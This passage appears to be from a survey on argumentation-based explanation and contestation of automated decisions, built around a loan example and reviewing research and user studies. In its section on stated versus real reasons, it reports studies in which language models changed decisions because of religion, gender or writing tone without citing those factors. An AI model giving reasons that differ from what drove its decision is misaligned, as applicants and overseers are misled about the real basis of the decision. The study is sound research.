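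Kim and Lee (2025), in *ILLC*, describe one way to do the compression. It groups neurons that behave alike across a dataset and replaces each group with a single neuron, averaging the incoming weights and adding up the outgoing ones. They measure two kinds of error, each added up over the cases in the dataset:

```
output error     = Σ (network's output − graph's output)²
structural error = Σ (neuron's activation − its group's activation)²
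```

A small made-up network for the loan decision shows what can go wrong. One neuron has an activation of 1 if the applicant's income varied and 0 otherwise, and it adds 0.5 to the risk score when it is 1. A second neuron does the same for late payments but adds 0.1. Suppose that in the bank's data, the people with varied incomes are the same people who paid late. The two neurons then have the same activations across the data, so the method merges them. The merged neuron takes each input with a weight of 0.5 and has an outgoing weight of 0.6.

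| Applicant | Risk in the network | Risk in the merged graph |
|---|---|---|
| Varied income and late payments | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 |
| Varied income, no late payments | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The graph gives late payments and varied income equal weight, but the network gives late payments a fifth of the weight it gives varied income. Both errors are still zero for everyone in the bank's data. The mistake shows up only with someone like the applicant on parental leave, whose income varied but who never paid late. If the bank refuses anyone with a risk above 0.4, the network refuses this applicant, while the graph contains a case for accepting them.

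In practice, compression loses information. Kim and Lee tested it on networks that classify breast tumours as benign or malignant. They compress one layer at a time and recalculate the activations before compressing the next, so later layers can partly correct for earlier errors. In a network with 20 hidden layers of 100 neurons each, this reduced the output error by about a fifth compared with the usual method, from 0.0131 to 0.0104, but the structural error by only 6%, from 0.4342 to 0.4084. Keeping more groups would lose less information but give a person more arguments to read. A large graph may also need explaining, for instance with scores for how much each argument contributed. In *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks*, Peacock, Mansi and colleagues examine how compression affects such scores.

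The survey *Argumentation and Machine Learning* (2024) explains that a single argument may stand for a whole set of neurons in a layer. Such an argument has a strength and attackers, but no claim or premises that an applicant could dispute. Someone has to label it, and a label like "unstable income" may describe only some of what activates those neurons.

Whether people find the result sensible is a poor test of the label. In *Deep Argumentative Explanations*, Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2020) drew arguments from networks' inner layers and found that people could understand these arguments and that the arguments matched people's judgement. But if a network relies on something people would reject, a faithful explanation ought to look wrong to them.

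The arguments in *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (2025) are less closely tied to the network's mechanics. Two agents, trained to disagree, argue about a classifier's output using features they learnt in training. One of the paper's measures of faithfulness is how often their arguments lead to the classifier's answer. This measure compares only outputs, so the agents could reach the same answer as the classifier for different reasons.

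Some designers defend a model's decision by citing past cases rather than trying to reproduce the model's reasoning. Shaheen and colleagues describe a game by Prakken and Ratsma that does this for a classifier. The bank would present an earlier applicant with a similar file whom it also refused. An opponent could point out differences between the two, or cite a similar applicant who got the loan. The explanation succeeds if the bank's side can answer every reply. This shows whether the refusal is consistent with the bank's past decisions, but not how the classifier reached it. If the bank has always treated parental leave as unstable income, the old cases will support doing so again.

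### Language models as writers and translators

A language model can produce arguments on almost any subject without a rule base or access to a classifier's neurons. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write the arguments but leaves the decision to a formula, DF-QuAD. Given a claim, the model writes one argument for it and one against. In a larger version, it also writes one for and one against each of those arguments. In a separate step, the model rates each argument from 0% to 100%, and these ratings become the starting strengths. DF-QuAD then calculates the strength of the claim, and the system calls the claim true if that strength is above 0.5.

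One example is the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The model scores the supporting argument 0.85 and the attacking one 0.70. If the claim started at a neutral 0.5, its final strength would be 0.5 + 0.5 · (0.85 − 0.70) = 0.575. The published figure is 0.75, which the formula gives only if the claim started at about 0.71, so most of the confidence in the answer came from that starting value.

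The accuracy results show how much this starting number matters. Freedman and colleagues tested language models from 2024 and earlier on sets of 500 claims, half of them true. The table gives some of their results for graphs with one argument on each side.

| Model and type of claim | Model's confidence in the claim, no arguments | Arguments, neutral start | Arguments, start set by the model's confidence |
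|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, medical | 82% | 74% | 83% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, multi-step reasoning | 70% | 56% | 70% |
| Mixtral, common misconceptions | 77% | 72% | 81% |
| Mistral, medical | 57% | 50% | 53% |

Starting from the model's own confidence rating beat a neutral start in 21 of the 22 combinations of model and dataset. But with that start, adding the arguments never changed accuracy by more than four percentage points from that of the rating alone. The arguments may have corrected some answers and made others wrong, and newer models may write better arguments. Still, on these figures, much of the accuracy seems to come from the confidence rating, which has no argument behind it.

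Models can also invent facts or leave out good arguments. Dejl, Williams and Toni take the arguments from written guidelines instead of the model's general knowledge, so people can check them against the source text (*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, 2026). Vasileiou and colleagues want every argument linked to its source passage. They also cite evidence that language models do well on separate steps of preparing an argument but worse when the steps are chained together, because errors carry over.

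A language model could also have the more modest role of translator. The bank could keep its arguments in logic and use the model to put them into plain English, then turn the applicant's replies back into logic. Mirsky and colleagues point out that formal guarantees hold only if the arguments extracted from language are accurate and complete. For example, the model might translate "The variation came from parental leave" into an existing statement such as "the applicant had a gap in employment". The formal system would then follow every rule but count the applicant's best objection as an argument for the bank. Mistakes in translating from logic to English are harder to notice, because the model may fluently add a plausible reason that was never in the formal argument.

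### Do the stated reasons match the real ones?

A language model could decide on the loan and then discuss its decision freely, without any formal system. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions the factors that affect their decisions, on tasks that included loan approval.

Their program has a language model suggest details that might matter, such as an applicant's gender or tone. The program then writes two versions of each application that differ only in that detail and compares the tested model's decisions. A detail counts as an unstated influence if it shifts approvals by a statistically significant amount and the tested model cites it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed. They tested seven models, most of them from 2025, on 2,500 synthetic loan applications.

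In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, Claude Sonnet 4 reached different decisions without citing religion in either. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Across all the applications, it approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of responses where the decision changed.

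Five of the seven models favoured women by roughly two to three points, but their output didn't mention it. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 favoured formally written applications by 3.3 and 4.4 points. These shifts are small, so most decisions didn't depend on the detail being tested. Some rewrites may also have changed more than the intended detail, although the researchers discarded 42% of the candidate details for that reason.

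They checked the method by giving a model preferences and instructing it to hide them. The program found 34 of 40. When they told the model to state its preferences openly, the program correctly flagged none as unstated.

The method probably misses some influences, since it can find only those that the first language model suggests. It also counts a detail as stated even if the model mentions it only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast often did this, for instance calling demographic details "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". A detail dismissed this way could still affect a model's decision.

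Arcuschin and colleagues examined reasoning that models wrote while deciding, not answers to an applicant's questions. But a free conversation is no more certain to reveal why the model decided as it did. An applicant who asked about the debt ratio would get a sensible discussion of it, and could spend the whole conversation on a figure that the model would have excused in someone else's application.

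### Winning with reasons that played no part

Suppose the bank's model refused a loan to the applicant on parental leave because the application was informally written. A separate dialogue system, which has no access to that reason, defends the refusal by arguing that the applicant's income varied. When the applicant mentions the leave, the system replies that their pay hasn't gone back up since. The applicant has no answer and concedes. EQR, DR-Arg and argumentative exchanges all judge a dialogue without considering how the bank reached its decision, so none of them would reveal that the applicant could have had the loan by writing more formally.

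The same model would have lent to someone with the same pay record and a more formal writing style, so the bank doesn't act on the reason it gives, which is that the applicant's pay hasn't recovered. The explanation also misleads the applicant, who will wait for their pay to recover when they should rewrite the application. The bank might fairly defend this one refusal by replying that a good argument is good whatever caused the decision. If the applicant's pay really hasn't recovered, lending to them may be unwise, and a person who decides on instinct can still find sound reasons afterwards.

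A stronger reply is to compute the decision from the arguments. Freedman and colleagues call their explanations faithful because a fixed calculation derives the answer from the arguments and their strengths. If the bank worked this way, every argument in the explanation would also be in the calculation, and tone could not directly affect the formula.

Tone could still affect the numbers that go into the formula. Take the claim that the bank should refuse, with a neutral start of 0.5. The language model gives the argument from varied income a strength of 0.8, and gives the reply about parental leave 0.7 for an informal applicant and 0.9 for a formal one:

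```
informal: 0.5 + 0.5 · (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.55, so the bank refuses
formal:   0.5 − 0.5 · (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.45, so the bank approves
```

Both applicants see the same two arguments and a correct calculation. The informal applicant can see that the reply about leave scored 0.7, but not why it didn't score 0.9. The model also chooses which arguments to write. If it can write only one argument against refusing, it might pick the applicant's savings and leave out the parental leave.

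Computing the decision from a graph rules out reasons added afterwards, but the arguments and their scores become the opaque part of the system. That is still an improvement, because a score for one argument is easier to check than a whole decision. The bank could apply the paired test to the scores by changing only the tone of the application and having the model rate the argument about leave again. If the score rose from 0.7 to 0.9, the bank would know that it depended on more than the argument.

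## What happens when the person's objection is right

Winning the argument about parental leave doesn't by itself get the applicant a loan. Once the bank has conceded that the leave caused the dips in income, it could respond in any of these ways:

| What the bank does | This applicant | The next applicant back from leave |
|---|---|---|
| Records in the transcript that leave caused the variation | Still has no loan | Gets a refusal for the same reason |
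| Reassesses this application, taking the leave into account | May get the loan | Gets a refusal and has to make the same objection |
| Changes how it treats variation that comes from leave | May get the loan | Doesn't need to object |

Recording the objection has some value, because a loan officer or an ombudsman can read it later. But an applicant who reads "We accept that leave caused the dips" will probably expect the bank to act on it, so a bank that only keeps records should say so. Reassessing one application helps the person who complained, but two people with identical payslips can then get different answers because only one of them objected. Changing the general rule treats them alike, but a mistaken change will affect every similar case.

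The field uses the word contestation for a challenge that can change a decision or the system behind it, so an objection that the bank merely records doesn't qualify. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, discuss a very similar loan. Their imaginary bank uses three rules:

```
employed, with no career breaks  →  continuously employed
continuously employed            →  approve
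not continuously employed        →  refuse
```

A person might challenge the output, the reasoning in one case, or the whole model. An applicant can challenge a bank's refusal without having heard any explanation. An applicant who has seen the rules can make the stronger objection that the bank treats parental leave as a break in employment and so disadvantages anyone who takes it. A feature attribution that listed "career breaks" would show that the breaks mattered but not how the bank reasoned from them. A regulator could object to the rules without any particular applicant in mind.

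Leofante and colleagues suggest revising the first rule to allow exceptions for parental leave or training, which would affect all later decisions. The bank could also override this one refusal and keep the rule as it is. It could do either, whether the applicant challenged the rule or only their own refusal.

### Changing a weighted graph

If the bank calculates its decisions from a weighted argument graph, an objection can change them directly. Suppose it approves a loan when the claim *approve* has a final strength above 0.5. The claim starts at 0.5. The argument *unreliable*, that the applicant's varied income is unreliable, attacks it with a strength of 0.8, and *low debt* supports it with a strength of 0.3. With the DF-QuAD formula, the result is a refusal:

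```
approve = 0.5 − 0.5 · (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.25
```

The applicant now adds *leave* as an attack on *unreliable*, and the bank gives it a starting strength of 0.6:

```
unreliable = 0.8 − 0.8 · 0.6          = 0.32
approve    = 0.5 − 0.5 · (0.32 − 0.3) = 0.49
```

This falls just short. The employer's letter then supports *leave* with a strength of 0.5:

```
leave      = 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.5          = 0.8
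unreliable = 0.8 − 0.8 · 0.8          = 0.16
approve    = 0.5 + 0.5 · (0.3 − 0.16) = 0.57
```

The bank approves the loan, and anyone who reads the graph can see that the letter made the difference.

The bank could instead lower the starting strength of *unreliable* from 0.8 to 0.2, which would bring *approve* to 0.55 without mentioning leave. But that would treat variation in income as weak evidence whatever its cause, which is a more general claim than the applicant made.

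The bank could also keep believing the argument but count it for less. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) gives every attack and support a weight from 0 to 1, and multiplies the attacking or supporting argument's strength by that weight. An argument's starting strength represents how strongly the bank believes it, while the weight represents how relevant it is. If a wealthy relative guaranteed the repayments, the applicant's income would be just as unreliable, but that would matter less. Reducing the weight of the attack from 1 to 0.25 gives an effective attack of 0.8 · 0.25 = 0.2, and *approve* again ends at 0.55.

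### Calculating what would change the decision

An applicant usually can't tell how much evidence would be enough, but a program with access to the graph can work it out. In *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026) define a strength change explanation as a set of new starting strengths that would put the final strengths of certain arguments in a desired order. In their credit example, one argument stands for accepting the application and another for rejecting it, and the applicant wants the first to end up stronger. The definition specifies which arguments' starting strengths may change.

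The same method can aim for a particular value. To bring *approve* to 0.55, the program adds a dummy argument with a starting strength of 0.55 and no links to anything, and looks for changes that make the two end up equal. Kampik and colleagues measure the size of a change by adding up how far each starting strength moves. For the loan, the smallest changes that work are:

| Starting strengths that may change | Change needed | Total change |
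|---|---|---|
| *unreliable* only | 0.8 → 0.2 | 0.60 |
| *low debt* only | 0.3 → 0.9 | 0.60 |
| *approve* only | None would work | |
| All three | *approve* 0.5 → 0.74, *unreliable* 0.8 → 0.56 | 0.48 |
| *leave* only, once the applicant has added it | 0.6 → 0.75 | 0.15 |

The last row is useful to the applicant because it shows that the objection is relevant and needs only somewhat better evidence. The row above it shows why the smallest change isn't always the best one. In the graph without *leave*, the smallest change that would get this loan approved is to make the system more willing to lend in general and have it give less weight to varied income. Neither adjustment relates to this applicant's circumstances.

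The calculation also can't show that a change is justified, because it would produce the same result for someone who had invented the leave. It should be used to identify what the parties should investigate, and evidence must then determine the strengths.

Sometimes no change is enough. Even raising the starting strength of *approve* to 1 would bring its final strength only to 0.5. Kampik and colleagues also prove that no strength change explanation exists if the arguments that may change have no path to the ones whose order should change. This would happen if a bank let applicants dispute only arguments with no bearing on the refusal, and a program could warn applicants before they collected documents.

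Yin and colleagues prove a similar result for weights. A claim is strongest when every support has weight 1 and every attack has weight 0. It is weakest when the attacks on the claim itself have weight 1, its direct supports have weight 0, and its attackers are as strong as possible. Every value in between is attainable. In the original loan graph, *approve* can range from 0.1 to 0.65, so no reweighting could bring it to 0.7.

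Finding a suitable change is harder in a large graph. Yin and colleagues' program increases each weight by a tiny amount, measures the effect on the claim, and then adjusts all the weights to bring the claim closer to its target. It repeats this until the claim is within 0.01 of the target. On random graphs of 10 to 100 arguments, it always succeeded, in under 1.5 seconds on average. The researchers had set each target halfway between the lowest and highest attainable values, so a solution always existed. They didn't examine whether the new weights would make sense to people.

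Kampik and colleagues had more mixed results with changing starting strengths. They searched random graphs of 59 to 104 arguments, arranged in layers like a neural network, for changes that would put three or eight final arguments in a given order. The search succeeded in 99% to 100% of graphs when every argument's starting strength could change, in 24% to 87% when only those in the middle layers could, and in at most 3% when only those in the first layer could.

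In a graph drawn from a lending model, the first layer would represent facts about the applicant, which are often all the applicant can dispute. That makes the 3% figure discouraging, but putting several arguments in an exact order is harder than turning a refusal into an approval. The search may also have missed solutions, because it stopped after 100 steps and can get stuck.

### Correcting later cases

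In the graphs so far, adding *leave* helps only one applicant. ArgEval, which Dejl and colleagues presented in March 2026, builds general graphs and reuses them for every case, so a correction can carry over to later cases.

The method begins with written policies, such as a bank's lending rules. A language model reads them in short sections, lists the available options, such as approving, refusing or asking for more documents, and links each option to the passages that mention it. The model then writes arguments for and against each option, gives each argument a starting strength, and states the conditions under which it applies. It also turns these conditions into a form that a program can check. For example, the argument "Varied income is unreliable" might apply only if monthly pay varied by more than 30%.

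A language model extracts the relevant facts from each application. The program removes every argument whose condition isn't met, along with any arguments attached below it. It then calculates the strength of each option from the remaining arguments. The applicant can see which arguments counted, and the bank can correct the extracted facts, the arguments, their strengths or their conditions.

To deal with the objection about leave, the bank could add *leave* to the general graph as an attack on *unreliable*, on the condition that parental leave caused the variation and has ended. It would also have to add parental leave to the list of facts that the model looks for. The alternative is to lower *unreliable* for everyone. Suppose two later applicants have the same payslips and the same low debt, but only one has been on leave and has a letter to prove it:

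| Correction to the general graph | *approve*, back from leave | *approve*, variation unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Add *leave* with its condition | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Lower *unreliable* to 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Both corrections fix the case that prompted them, so checking only that case wouldn't show how they differ. A bank should rerun a sample of past applications with each one before adopting either. The rerun would also identify applicants the bank had wrongly refused for the same reason.

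Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on treatment recommendations for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They narrowed 179 treatments extracted from four clinical guidelines to nine. They then created 360 patient descriptions from combinations of age, sex, tumour location, day-to-day functioning and the result for a genetic marker. Using rules that an oncologist had reviewed, they labelled each treatment for each patient as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended, which produced 3,240 labels. The table shows how often each method's scores matched these labels with two open-weight language models from 2025.

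| Method | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 87.8% | 86.3% |
| New graphs for every patient, best version | 86.8% | 86.2% |
| ArgEval, best of eight versions | 84.9% | 88.2% |
| ArgEval, worst of eight versions | 44.3% | 62.8% |

ArgEval can match the other methods, and it needed much less computation because it reuses its graphs. But its accuracy depends heavily on the settings, and nobody would know in advance which version would do best. An error in a general graph also affects every patient the graph applies to.

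The measure is also lenient. A score from 0.5 to 1 matches "recommended", one from 0.25 to 0.75 matches "maybe recommended", and one from 0 to 0.5 matches "not recommended". If the endpoints count, a program that gave every treatment exactly 0.5 would be marked right every time. Dejl and colleagues also measured how well each method ranked the treatments, which would detect such a program.

They then tried correcting a version that had matched 80.1% of the labels. For one patient, it had wrongly favoured surgery and a long course of radiotherapy. The graph already contained the argument that a shorter course usually suits elderly patients better, but arguments about the patient's good general condition outweighed it. The researchers adjusted the strengths of the arguments on both sides until the long course scored just under 0.5. They also clarified the descriptions of two facts so that the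 language model would identify surgery as unsuitable for a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain.

These corrections, based on a single patient, raised the match to 87.8% across all the patients, a net gain of about 250 labels. This is good evidence that a correction can carry over to other patients, but the gain probably overstates what a typical correction would achieve, because the patients were so similar. A third had a tumour in the thalamus, for example. Moving a score from just above 0.5 to just below it can also change many matches at once. The researchers also knew the right answer when they made the corrections. They didn't test what happens when someone confidently makes a wrong correction, which would spread to other cases in the same way.

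### Who checks the facts

A system that accepts every objection, as the most trusting machine in the simulated exchanges did, is easy to exploit. In the loan graph, giving *leave* a strength of 1 based only on the applicant's word would bring *approve* to 0.65. Mirsky and colleagues warn that people may misrepresent their circumstances to get a better arrangement, and that sycophantic systems favour agreement over useful correction. If the bank also updated its general graph after each conversation, one false claim could affect thousands of decisions.

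A system that accepts no objections has the opposite fault. If the bank gave both *leave* and the employer's letter a strength of 0, *approve* would stay at 0.25 even if the letter was genuine. The applicant could ask questions, object and receive answers, but could not change the result. This may be worse than an ordinary refusal letter, because it takes up the applicant's time and might discourage them from complaining to someone who could help.

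The sensible course is to let the strength of an objection depend on evidence, but the objection about leave raises several questions that need different evidence:

- **Was the applicant on leave?** The payslips may already list parental pay, in which case a program can check. Otherwise, an employee can confirm the letter with the employer, with the applicant's permission.
- **Did the leave cause the dips?** A program can compare the dates of the leave with the payslips.
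- **Does variation from leave predict missed payments?** The applicant can't be expected to know. The bank's risk analysts can look at how earlier borrowers repaid after returning from leave.
- **Should the general rule change?** Someone with responsibility for lending policy should decide, after seeing how the change would affect other applicants.

The chatbot that conducts the conversation shouldn't settle any of these disputes alone, since a well-written message could change its decision without adding evidence. Passing every dispute to a loan officer who has two minutes for each doesn't help either. Mirsky and colleagues point out that referring a decision to a person is ineffective if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to judge it. They also recommend that systems keep links to the evidence, which would let the officer open the letter.

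Strict checks can also hurt honest applicants. One whose employer has closed may be unable to get a letter, while a dishonest applicant can forge one. The bank could accept other proof, such as records of parental benefits, and ask for more of it when the loan is large. Some applicants will struggle to make their case at all. Leofante and colleagues cite proposals to let representatives object on a person's behalf, or to let people object as a group. A group would also help show that a refusal was part of a pattern.

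### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. As adopted, it lets a bank decide on a loan this way if the decision is necessary for a contract or the applicant explicitly consents. The bank must then give the applicant at least the right to have a person intervene, to express their point of view, and to contest the decision. Article 22 doesn't apply if a loan officer genuinely makes the decision.

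Article 86 of the AI Act can apply even then. As adopted in 2024, it covers significant decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. A person who believes such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

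It is not entirely clear when this right starts to apply. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and the exceptions in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended text, don't mention Article 86. But according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for this category of high-risk system apply only from 2 December 2027. Those rules include the one that classifies such systems as high-risk, so a bank might argue that applicants can't rely on Article 86 until then.

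Neither article requires a dialogue. A bank could comply with Article 86 by sending a clear letter, and with Article 22 by providing an objection form that is read by an employee with the power to reverse the refusal. A dialogue game could make both rights easier to use, but a fully automated one wouldn't satisfy Article 22 unless the applicant could also reach a person. Neither article requires the bank to change the rule for the next applicant after a successful objection.

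## What tests with people have found

The law may give a refused applicant the right to an explanation or an objection, but only tests with people can show whether a dialogue helps them use that right. Vasileiou and colleagues tested DR-Arg with people, using a scenario in which a new cleaning robot called Roomie wouldn't go online. Participants first read a story about unpacking Roomie a month after buying the full package. In the story, a red icon read "DISCONNECTED", although the app listed the robot as connected, the cable was secure, and a flashing light suggested the internet port was in use.

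Everyone began by asking "Why are you disconnected?" Then 49 people received a one-shot explanation, which a solver had computed on the assumption that they knew only what was in the story. The other 48 could answer Roomie by picking from four prewritten questions, which served as counterarguments, and could stop whenever they liked. Both groups then took a quiz of four multiple-choice questions and rated the explanations.

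| | One-shot | Dialogue, everyone | Dialogue, one question asked | Dialogue, several asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 49 | 48 | 11 | 37 |
| Comprehension, out of 4 | 0.30 | 2.60 | 1.18 | 3.02 |
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 2.94 | 3.57 | 3.09 | 3.74 |

The two main groups differed significantly on both measures, and Vasileiou and colleagues conclude that the dialogue is more effective. But the one-shot group's score is suspiciously low. Each quiz question had four options, so guessing would produce an average score of about 1.0, or about 49 correct answers out of 196 across the group's 49 people. The group gave about 15. Bad luck can't plausibly explain that, and neither can lack of effort, since careless clicking would also average about 1.0.

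The quiz's wrong options probably explain part of this result. The correct answer to why the light was flashing was a low battery, but one wrong option was that the port was in use, as the story had suggested. Someone who had learnt nothing about the battery would choose that option and do worse than someone guessing. So the one-shot text seems to have left out facts that the quiz tested.

The poor results are harder to explain for the question about why Roomie had no connection, because every participant had asked about that. The average score of 0.30 over the whole quiz means at most 30% of the group got this question right. Most had just read an explanation of the disconnection but couldn't pick its cause, a hardware lock, from four options. In the example that opens the paper, Roomie's brief explanation mentions an outdated app and an expired licence, which would have answered two of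 the other questions. Either participants saw a different text, they couldn't connect it with the options, or the printed score is wrong.

The people in the dialogue group also received more information, since each question they picked brought another reply. Those who asked only one question scored 1.18, not much better than guessing. Those who asked several scored 3.02, but they had chosen to continue, and may have been more careful readers or keener on the $2 bonus for correct answers. The satisfaction score has a smaller problem. One of its three statements was "I would have liked to ask more questions to improve my understanding". Agreeing with this is a complaint and has to lower the score, but people who weren't allowed to ask anything were always likely to agree.

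### Giving both groups the same information

Two extra groups would separate the effect of dialogue from the effect of getting more information. One group would get a single page with every answer the dialogue could have given. If they did as well as the dialogue group, the benefit would come from the information. Each person in the other group would read a transcript of someone else's dialogue, without choosing any of its content. If they did as well, the benefit would come from the selection and order of the answers and not from taking part. Assigning the number of questions at random would address the problem of people choosing how many to ask.

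Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) made the first of these comparisons in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*. They recruited 200 people to learn how a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Participants first guessed the model's predictions for some cases without help, then studied other cases with explanations, and finally tried the original cases again. One group read a report containing all the available answers. The other group chose questions from a list and got the answers in a chat window.

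The dialogue group predicted the model significantly better in the final test, even though the other group had received every answer in a report. The published test statistic implies that a randomly chosen person from the dialogue group would beat one from the report group about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. This advantage is worthwhile but much smaller than the one in the robot study. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how well they thought they understood the model, their confidence, or their test scores during the learning phase.

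Mindlin and colleagues analysed data from only 107 of the 200 participants. They excluded, among others, people who justified their final answers by "Work Life Balance", a random attribute that they had added as an attention check and that always ranked last in the explanations. This removed people who hadn't learnt much from the explanations, so the result may not hold for less attentive readers.

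The researchers also compared the 15 people in the dialogue group who improved most with the 15 who improved least. Those who improved most asked more questions. They typically began by asking which attributes mattered most, then asked what would happen if a single attribute changed. Many of those who improved least went straight to single attributes. This doesn't prove that the order of questions caused the difference, since better learners may ask better questions. Both groups rated the answers about changing a single attribute as the least useful, although the people who improved most had used them heavily.

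This is good evidence for letting people choose what to hear. But participants could only ask questions, not tell the model that it was wrong.

### What people ask for

Stepin and colleagues let people question a classifier about a basketball player's position, a style of beer or a thyroid diagnosis until they were ready to accept or reject its prediction. They collected 60 transcripts, some from the same people. The dialogues had 14 moves on average and took a median of just over four and a half minutes. Participants asked for explanations in 57 of the 60 dialogues, 331 times in total.

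Participants asked for an alternative to nearly half of the 76 counterfactuals they were offered, and usually stopped after the second one. Stepin and colleagues take these requests as evidence that a system needs varied explanations to offer. Participants may also have asked out of curiosity, or because they had no other way to respond to an unhelpful answer. One participant complained that the alternative contained nothing new because it was about the same style of beer as the first.

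Almost everyone eventually accepted the system's prediction. The researchers had picked three cases in which the classifier was correct, so accepting was the right choice, but their acceptance doesn't show that the dialogue helped participants judge whether a prediction was right. The basketball classifier was right only 54% of the time in testing, and no request available in the game would have revealed this to participants. One participant, who reported believing the system throughout because it "had the numbers", would presumably have accepted a wrong prediction too.

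The study had no comparison group. In *Tell me more* (2024), 54 people used a chatbot that explained an AI system's outputs. Those who could ask follow-up questions reported greater satisfaction than those who couldn't. But Stepin and colleagues cite earlier research in which users generally preferred tables to text and text to conversation.

A chatbot for patients uses EQR, the protocol in which either side can win, lose or draw, but testing has only been planned. *EQRbot* describes a study that would record how often patients start a conversation, how long it lasts, what they ask most, and how satisfied they are with the explanations. These measures would show whether patients want to use the chatbot, but a separate test would be needed to find out whether they understand their treatment better afterwards.

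### Following wrong advice

People should follow an AI system's advice when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong. To measure whether they do, researchers have to include cases in which the system makes mistakes. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) used an AI that was right 70% of the time. The 306 participants decided whether each of ten loan applicants was creditworthy, first alone and then with the chance to change their decision after seeing the AI's prediction.

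One of the five groups saw only the prediction. A second could also open a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including feature attributions and counterfactuals. A third got the same explanations by choosing questions in a chat. A fourth used a version of this chat that also compared the AI's reasons with the participant's own. The fifth could type anything to a chatbot based on GPT-4, a language model from 2023.

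| Explanation | Accuracy | Took right advice after a wrong first decision | Kept a right first decision against wrong advice | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 min |
| Chat with set questions | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 min |
| Chat that compares reasons | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 min |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 min |

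The differences in accuracy are not statistically significant, but people's behaviour changed considerably. Every kind of explanation made people much less likely to keep a correct decision when the AI contradicted it, and this effect was significantly stronger with the GPT-4 chatbot than with the dashboard. The ordinary chat helped people accept correct advice, but its users also gave up more of their own correct decisions than people who had no explanation. Participants averaged 64.5% accuracy overall and would have done better by copying the AI every time. If a study reported only accuracy, a system could therefore score better because it made people follow the AI without thinking.

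The abstract reports better understanding with a chat than with the dashboard, but the planned test found no significant difference. On an objective measure, the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the other groups that received explanations. The researchers suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something better than they do. However, the objective measure is flawed because it compared the three attributes that participants said had influenced their own decisions with the attributes that mattered most to the model. Someone who understood that the model relied on variation in income, but thought it shouldn't, would get a low score.

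None of these chats could change the AI's prediction in response to an objection. The system in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024) could. Participants judged applications to graduate school, with or without an AI that was right about only half of them. In the deliberation group, each person first wrote down how much every attribute, such as grades, should raise or lower an applicant's chances. The AI then gave its own figures, and the two discussed the attributes on which they disagreed. After each exchange the AI updated its opinion:

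```
new opinion = (c · AI's opinion + s · person's opinion) / (c + s)
```

Here c is the AI's confidence in its prediction and s is the strength of the person's argument, both from 0 to 1. Suppose the AI estimates that an applicant's grades add 13 percentage points to the chance of admission, while the participant thinks they subtract 5. If c and s are both 0.6, the AI's estimate moves to the midpoint, 4. If s is only 0.3, it moves to 7. GPT-3.5, a language model, calculated s by scoring the argument on nine criteria, such as clarity, evidence and logic. Any argument with a strength above 0 moves the AI's estimate towards the person's, even if the AI was right, and clear writing alone can increase the shift.

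The study had 153 participants. The table compares the 48 who deliberated with the 51 who saw the AI's recommendation and a feature attribution.

| | Deliberation | Recommendation and attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.8% | 52.4% |
| Went along with wrong advice | 47% | 65% |
| Failed to use right advice | 32% | 29% |
| Median time per decision | 236 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Trust in the AI, out of 7 | 4.47 | 5.52 |

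All these differences are significant except the one for correct advice. The 54 people who worked without AI had an accuracy between those of the other two groups, and it did not differ significantly from either. If the error rates stayed the same with a better AI, deliberation would produce more correct decisions as long as the AI was wrong in more than about one case in seven. Sekwenz and colleagues' figures for reports of illegal posts gave almost the same threshold, and both estimates are equally rough.

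Deliberation also helped some people notice an unfair pattern. The model added 11 points for applicants from the United States and subtracted 4 for applicants from Asia, and 15 of the 48 participants objected to this or asked about it. One asked why country mattered at all. The applicant on parental leave needs to make a similar challenge, disputing the use of a fact without denying the fact.

Participants had mixed feelings about an AI that changed its position. Of the 48 participants, 25 said this improved the experience, 13 were unsure how or why the AI had changed its position, and 11 thought it changed too much. One wondered whether the AI had really responded to the argument or was programmed to give way, and given its formula, both were true.

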